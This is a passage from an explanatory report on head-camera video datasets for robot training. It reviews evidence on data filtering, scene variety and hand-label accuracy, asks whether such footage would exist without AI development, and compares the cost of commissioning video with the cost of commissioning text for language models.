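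Raw Ego4D might do harm because it includes people walking around and watching television, and learning to predict how those scenes change does little to help a robot grasp a cup. But Amirian and colleagues report that the differences were only one or two percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence for filtering than for a large benefit from Ego4D.

The team tried adding 150, 450 and 1,500 hours of suitable video from Open-AoE, whose makers had already selected and described the clips. As the hours increased, success rose steadily in the changed conditions but hardly changed in familiar ones.

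A test on a real robot was less encouraging. The model completed 20 of 50 attempts, while π0.5, which had learned from more robot data, completed 22. When the team changed the lighting, covered the table or added distracting objects, the model succeeded in 26 of 60 attempts and π0.5 in 28. The model was better than π0.5 at moving a cucumber but worse at passing a flower from one hand to the other.

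Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, also found modest gains. They kept about 1,850 of 18,000 raw hours of human video, then trained models on 1% to 100% of those hours, with the same robot data each time. Going from 1% to 100% raised success in a simulated kitchen from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. Each success rate comes from 240 attempts, so the gains amount to 13 or 14 extra successes. Either gain could be chance, but both models improved, and their errors in predicting wrist movement also fell.

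Predictions of finger position and wrist rotation didn't improve consistently. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the estimated hand positions are too inaccurate to show small movements, and that human and robot hands differ too much. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' finding that finger labels help, because a policy can benefit from the labels even if more hours of them bring little further improvement.

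### Variety or repetition?

Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety directly by collecting more than 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers. As Amirian and colleagues describe the study, performance stopped improving after about 50 demonstrations for each combination of place and object. Adding new places helped much more. When a robot learned to pour water, its score rose from 0.14 with training data from one place to 0.74 with data from 16. Using four objects instead of one in each of the 16 places made no difference. With 32 places and 50 demonstrations in each, the robots succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new surroundings.

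For someone commissioning head-camera video, this suggests moving on to another kitchen or workshop instead of filming the same person repeat a task hundreds of times. The evidence is indirect, though, because people using grippers move much more like robots than people using their bare hands do.

Richard Li's team reached a similar conclusion with recordings of bare hands. Combined with robot data from three environments, their 28 hours of natural cooking video gave a success rate of 41.5%, while 145 hours of EgoDex's tabletop recordings gave 19.4%. The team thinks the cooking video did better because its scenes are more varied, but the two collections also differ in their cameras and in how people moved.

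*Ego Guidance*, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from increasing the variety of scenes, objects or actions while keeping the number of clips at 200,000. The clips with the most varied objects gave worse results. Perhaps adding variety helps most when there is very little to begin with. Lin and colleagues started with a single place, while the *Ego Guidance* team drew all its clips from a collection that already covered 8,000 tasks.

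### Open questions

It is still unclear how precise the hand labels need to be. Hughes and colleagues point out that errors in the estimated hand positions carry over into the training examples. Richard Li's team first trained with hand positions located accurately by several cameras, then repeated the training with positions that software had estimated from a single camera. The success rate fell from 41.5% to 24.7%, still about twice the robot-only result. Adding artificial errors to the accurate positions also reduced the benefit, and larger errors reduced it more.

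The loss varied by task. Estimated positions worked slightly better for picking up an object but much worse for pouring, where success fell from 26.7% to 1.7%. These results came from only 28 hours of video. Zheng and colleagues got large gains from thousands of hours with imprecise labels, so more video may partly compensate for errors. Testing this would require training on the same 10,000 hours twice, once with single-camera estimates and once with more accurate positions. RoboCap-10k would suit such a test because each hat has six cameras.

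None of the results above measures the value of touch or force either. Researchers have started to combine egocentric demonstrations with touch readings, as in *Ego2Real* (2026), but today's large collections don't include them.

Amirian and colleagues also point out that no controlled study has changed the number of people in an egocentric collection while keeping the total hours the same, so it is uncertain whether paying 1,000 people for an hour each is better than paying ten people for 100 hours each. They add that no one has measured whether the motion sensor readings that many projects record improve a robot policy.

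For buyers, the most important missing comparison may be between commissioned footage and existing video. *HumanScale* selected its 5,000 hours from HumanNet, which is probably mostly web video, and still got better results than with robot data. *EgoMimic* and a later study by Kareer and colleagues show that a few hours of commissioned footage can help a great deal with a particular task. But none of these studies trains the same model on equal hours of commissioned and existing video, with the same filtering and labels.

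Reusing old recordings can also save money. In *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining* (2025), Qixiu Li, Yu Deng and colleagues describe a million short examples of hand movements that software extracted from existing collections. Ego4D supplied 77% of the frames. The researchers ignored the collections' human-written action labels because they often covered the wrong length of action or lacked exact start and end times. Models trained with the old labels did clearly worse. Much of the human annotation that made Ego4D so expensive was therefore of little use for this purpose, though the video was still valuable.

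## Would these recordings exist without model development?

Most of these recordings would not exist without model development. Hardly anyone except AI developers has a reason to pay for thousands of hours of footage of people sewing and soldering, and one person watching eight hours a day would need more than 34 years to get through Egocentric-100K. Engineers, psychologists and hobbyists have also filmed work and daily life for their own purposes, so some similar footage would exist without AI. There would probably be much less of it, and it would show different things.

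### What would be missing

Some recordings show activities that happened only because someone wanted to train a model. In the flats that Facebook staged near Seattle, people lifted weights, held whiteboard meetings and paid fake bills. In Karur, Objectways has a woman chop onions in an imitation kitchen. NPR reports that the company also pays Americans to film their own housework, because most of its clients for household video are American and a grip that is safe for the steel plates many Indians eat from could break a ceramic one. At least some of that housework would presumably have happened anyway.

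More often, the activity would have gone on without model developers, but almost nobody would have filmed it. RoboCap's wearers would still stitch shirts and harvest onions if nobody were training robots. Hughes and colleagues write that the hat is the only change to their work and that nobody repeats a task for the camera. Most of HubEgo's footage also shows people doing their usual jobs, although they choose when to record.

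Some people fall in between. Gao Bo, who films her housework in Shandong, would do laundry anyway, but she now cleans every day because of the camera.

A smaller part of the footage might exist anyway in a similar form. At Ego4D's site in Saudi Arabia, people recorded themselves snorkelling, cycling and playing golf. Many people film these activities for fun. They would be less likely to share hours of unedited video, but their holiday clips could be used to train a model only to recognise a coral reef.

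In Ego4D, about 12% of the footage comes from rooms that the researchers provided, and most of the rest shows things people would have done anyway. The companies that report millions of hours don't publish a similar breakdown. Companies that pay people specifically to do chores could have a much higher share of staged footage.

### Who is the footage for?

The makers of these datasets are mostly open about why they made them. Amirian and colleagues write that robots need training data from many homes and workplaces, and they name their own company, Hub Data, Inc., as the funder. Hughes and colleagues offer RoboCap-10k as pretraining data for robot policies. Grauman and colleagues made theirs with robots and augmented reality in mind.

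Ego4D's funding is slightly more mixed. The US National Institutes of Health supported the Georgia Tech team, which recorded friends playing games, and Grauman and colleagues suggest that models of social behaviour could help diagnose autism. A medical researcher might therefore have paid for some of this footage, but using it for diagnosis would still involve training a model.

RoboCap's file formats also suggest that people are expected to look at the data mainly to check it. Hughes and colleagues publish every episode in two versions. One is for training software and comes in 412 blocks of about 25 hours each. The other puts the six videos, the hand positions and the captions on a shared timeline so that a person can inspect them.

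The editing also suits models better than viewers. RoboCap-10k contains only stretches of at least ten seconds in which software can track both hands, which excludes breaks and one-handed work. Someone studying fatigue would want the pauses, and a documentary maker would want the conversations. HubEgo's makers also remove the sound, RoboCap's hats never record any, and both teams hide faces, but this is weak evidence because privacy would explain it even if the audience were human.

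Amirian and colleagues also balance the hours across types of task, so the dataset doesn't show how often people do each one. Balancing helps a model learn uncommon tasks but makes the dataset less useful to anyone studying a trade.

Whether developers remove sound and faces depends on what the model has to learn. Ego4D has audio for 2,535 of its 3,670 hours, partly because two of its benchmarks test whether models can follow a conversation.

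Licences are weaker evidence of who a dataset is meant for. The licence for HubEgo and RoboCap lets film-makers use the footage as freely as robot companies can. The agreement that HubEgo's contributors accepted is better evidence, because it specifically mentions training and testing AI and robots.

### The Gilbreths' films of workers

The closest precedent is the work of Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, American engineers who studied workers' movements more than a century ago to make jobs quicker and less tiring. Their clients included Macy's, Johnson & Johnson and the Red Cross, according to Purdue Libraries' *Purdue University Archives and Special Collections announces digitization of Gilbreth film* (2026).

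Frank Gilbreth amassed 250,000 feet of film, and the compilation *Original Films of Frank B. Gilbreth* (1945) contains selections shot between 1910 and 1924. They show people laying bricks, packing soap, typing and performing surgery. A foot of 35 mm film holds 16 pictures. At 16 pictures a second, a common speed for silent film, the whole collection would last:

250,000 × 16 ÷ 16 = 250,000 seconds ≈ 69 hours

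Ego4D is about 53 times as long.

*Motion Models* (Gilbreth and Gilbreth, 1915) traces the idea to Frank Gilbreth's first construction job, in 1885. Two expert bricklayers taught him different methods, and neither used the method he taught. Gilbreth noticed that each man had one set of movements for teaching, another for working slowly and a third for working fast. If this is generally true, a robot trained on staged demonstrations may learn different movements from the ones skilled people use on the job, which is a good argument for recording real shifts.

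The Gilbreths recorded movements in several steps:

1. They filmed the worker against a grid, with a very precise clock in the picture.
2. They attached a small electric light to the worker's hand and took a long-exposure photograph, so that the light drew the path of the hand.
3. They made the light flash at regular intervals. The distance between the marks then showed how fast the hand had moved.
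4. They used a camera that took stereoscopic pictures, which show depth.
5. They bent a wire into the shape of the path, so that a group of learners could look at it together.

RoboCap's software also turns pictures of hands into paths in three dimensions. The Gilbreths even wrote of using such records as data for "predicting behavior", but their learners were people. In *Applied Motion Study*, Gilbreth and Gilbreth (1918) describe projecting the films at normal speed and examining the pictures one at a time. They argue that teaching beginners the best method from the start matters even more than correcting experienced workers.

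This difference in audience probably explains much of the difference in scale. The Gilbreths wanted one standard method for each job, so they had little reason to keep filming once they had found it. A robot developer can still benefit from footage of a thousandth kitchen, because each kitchen has different objects, light and clutter.

Film was also expensive, so engineers with today's cameras might record more than 69 hours. Some factories still want this kind of information. Egolab gave its Indian clients reports on which workers were slow or idle, and a manager might pay for such reports even if nobody were building robots. But the manager would want the names and idle time that RoboCap's makers leave out, and would have little reason to publish the video.

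The Gilbreths' films have also reached people they weren't made for. The ones Purdue had already digitised get an average of 2,688 views a year, and researchers have used the wider collection to study women's work, ergonomics and architecture. Today's datasets could become historical sources too, although their makers have removed much of what a historian would look for.

### Babies, lifeloggers and skiers

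Developmental psychologists have a different reason to record egocentric video. For SAYCam, three young children wore head cameras for about two hours a week, from roughly six months old to about two and a half, so that researchers could study what children see and hear as they learn to talk. BabyView, a later collection, covers more families with better cameras. Each collection contains hundreds of hours of unscripted home life.

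SAYCam shows that long, unedited egocentric video would exist without robot developers. In form it is closer to Ego4D than the Gilbreths' films are. But a psychologist has to find families willing to record for months or years, and somebody has to transcribe the speech. Privacy is also a bigger concern with children, so psychologists usually share such video only with approved researchers. A human science project is therefore unlikely to produce a public collection of 100,000 hours.

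Neither collection is a perfect counterexample. SAYCam's makers expected computer scientists to use it too, and BabyView's makers present theirs partly as a challenge to AI developers to build models that learn from as little data as a child does. Researchers have since trained models on SAYCam, although it was recorded mainly for psychology.

Lifelogging means recording one's own life, usually to remember it. In the early 2000s, Microsoft researchers developed the SenseCam, a camera that hung from the neck and took a photograph about every 30 seconds. Other researchers tried it as a memory aid for people with amnesia. Over a 16-hour day the camera would take around 1,900 pictures, enough to help someone remember whom they met. Photographs taken that far apart are much less useful for teaching a robot to move its hands, because a typical RoboCap episode lasts 17.8 seconds and could fall entirely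 between two of them. Lifelogs are also private, so few people would publish theirs.

First-person videos made for entertainment are the strongest challenge to the claim that these recordings wouldn't exist without model development, because there may already be a lot of them. Skiers, cyclists and cooks film themselves and upload the videos, and HumanNet includes first-person video from the web. For popular sports, a developer may not need to commission new recordings.

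People have little reason to upload video of a day spent soldering, but that could change if camera glasses become common. If egocentric video then accumulates without dataset projects, as Hoque and colleagues expected, a larger share of future footage would exist without model development. However, the companies that sell the glasses may still be the only ones able to collect it.

### Why sponsors pay and then give the data away

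Facebook had a commercial interest in Ego4D. The company released its first camera glasses, made with Ray-Ban, in September 2021, a month before it announced the dataset. Grauman and colleagues write that an augmented-reality assistant able to answer questions about the wearer's past could give people "super-human memory". Facebook also used smart glasses to record its share of the video.

Facebook probably had to share the dataset to get most of it recorded, although keeping it private might seem to make more sense for a company with a product to improve. Facebook recorded only 400 of the 3,670 hours. The universities recorded the other 89%, and they would hardly have done so for a collection they couldn't use or publish. In return, Facebook led the annotation, which took far more labour than the filming. This exchange is an inference from who did what, because Grauman and colleagues describe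 only the shared goal of encouraging research.

Publishing a benchmark can also influence what other researchers work on. The sponsor chooses the questions, supplies the training examples and keeps some of the answers hidden for scoring. Research groups compete on those questions because it is an easy way to show that a new method is better. Grauman and colleagues say they wanted to start a new era of research on first-person vision. For the price of annotation and some prizes, Facebook got dozens of outside teams to work on problems its glasses would have to solve. It is reasonable to suspect that this was part of the appeal, but the company hasn't said so.

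Firms that sell data or equipment may have other motives. Hughes and colleagues work for the companies behind the RoboCap hat and the service that turned its recordings into hand positions. Releasing 10,000 hours of recordings lets potential customers test both. The HubEgo download form asks how people intend to use the dataset, so their answers would be useful sales leads. Hub Labs hasn't released its curation software, so customers who want more footage processed the same way would need the company.

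Free data may also help a young company attract investors and staff. None of the papers gives these reasons, so they remain guesses. The free releases make ordinary footage harder for the companies to sell, because a buyer can get 100,000 hours of video of manual labour for free before deciding what to order.

### Permission and cost

If a recording exists only because a developer ordered it, the developer can ask for permission before filming starts, though this doesn't always happen, as with the workers in Karur. The developer can't excuse itself by saying the footage was already public. It is also responsible for any filming of bystanders, since there would have been no camera without its order.

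If developers stopped using both kinds of video, people would still upload cooking videos to the web, but most filming of garment workers' shifts would end because developers order that footage. The extra pay for filming would end too.

Developers also have to pay for production, but not for all of it. RoboCap's wearers, for example, get their regular wages from their employers, who sell shirts. Recording existing work can be so cheap partly because the developer pays for the filming and somebody else pays for most of the activity. In a staged kitchen, the developer has to pay for everything, including the food.

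### Could developers commission text instead of scraping it?

Language models learn mainly from text that people wrote for other readers. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would have cost to pay people to write that text from scratch for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. They ignore the quality of the text and count only the words. They assume that people type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The cost per word is:

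3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) ≈ $0.0021

A trillion words would therefore cost about $2.1 billion. Kandpal and Raffel chose these assumptions to make the estimate too low. By their method, the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but producing its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing.

Even so, for every model Kandpal and Raffel studied, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. It would have cost 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Several recent datasets would have cost more than $10 billion each. Among ten organisations that train such models, the cost exceeded 10% of annual revenue for eight and total annual revenue for three.

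Commissioned video looks much more affordable because it involves far fewer hours, not because the labour is cheaper. An hourly wage of $3.85 is about 27 yuan, within the range that Chinese camera wearers earn. At that wage, $10 billion pays for 2.6 billion hours of typing, or 260 times the 10 million hours of video that JD.com plans to collect.

HumanNet contains a million hours of video, most of it found. Commissioning a million hours at Chinese sale prices would cost about $14 million to $43 million. Kandpal and Raffel cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost a similar amount, tens of millions of dollars. A large company could afford to replace HumanNet, though the new footage might be less varied than the web's. If robot models turn out to need billions of hours, as language models do, they would cost tens of billions of dollars to commission, and developers would probably go back to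 scraping.

A closer equivalent to RoboCap would be to pay people for copies of what they write anyway. Kandpal and Raffel discuss asking people to opt in, and point to WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations whose users agreed to share them. This is harder with existing web pages, because most don't identify their author in a form that software can read, so a developer wouldn't know whom to ask or pay.

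Developers could reduce the cost in several ways. Kandpal and Raffel cite an experiment in which a model could train on the same text four times with little loss of quality. If that held for the largest models, the cost of a $10 billion dataset could fall to $2.5 billion. Developers could also use public-domain and openly licensed text, whose authors no longer hold the rights or have agreed to reuse. Existing collections of such text contain hundreds of billions of words or more. Another option is to pay royalties from a model's revenue instead of a lump sum.

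Kandpal and Raffel consider the objection that developers owe writers nothing, just as a programmer who gets a raise after reading a helpful blog post doesn't have to share the raise with the blogger. Commissioning recordings avoids this objection because both sides agree on payment in advance. They also discuss the objection that only the richest companies could afford to pay for all the data, and this applies to commissioned recordings too. A university can't easily spend $43 million on video, so it would depend on whatever the companies chose to release.

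Commissioned text is already practical for smaller, specialised collections. For example, volunteers wrote and rated conversations for OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot, knowing the conversations would be used to train a model.
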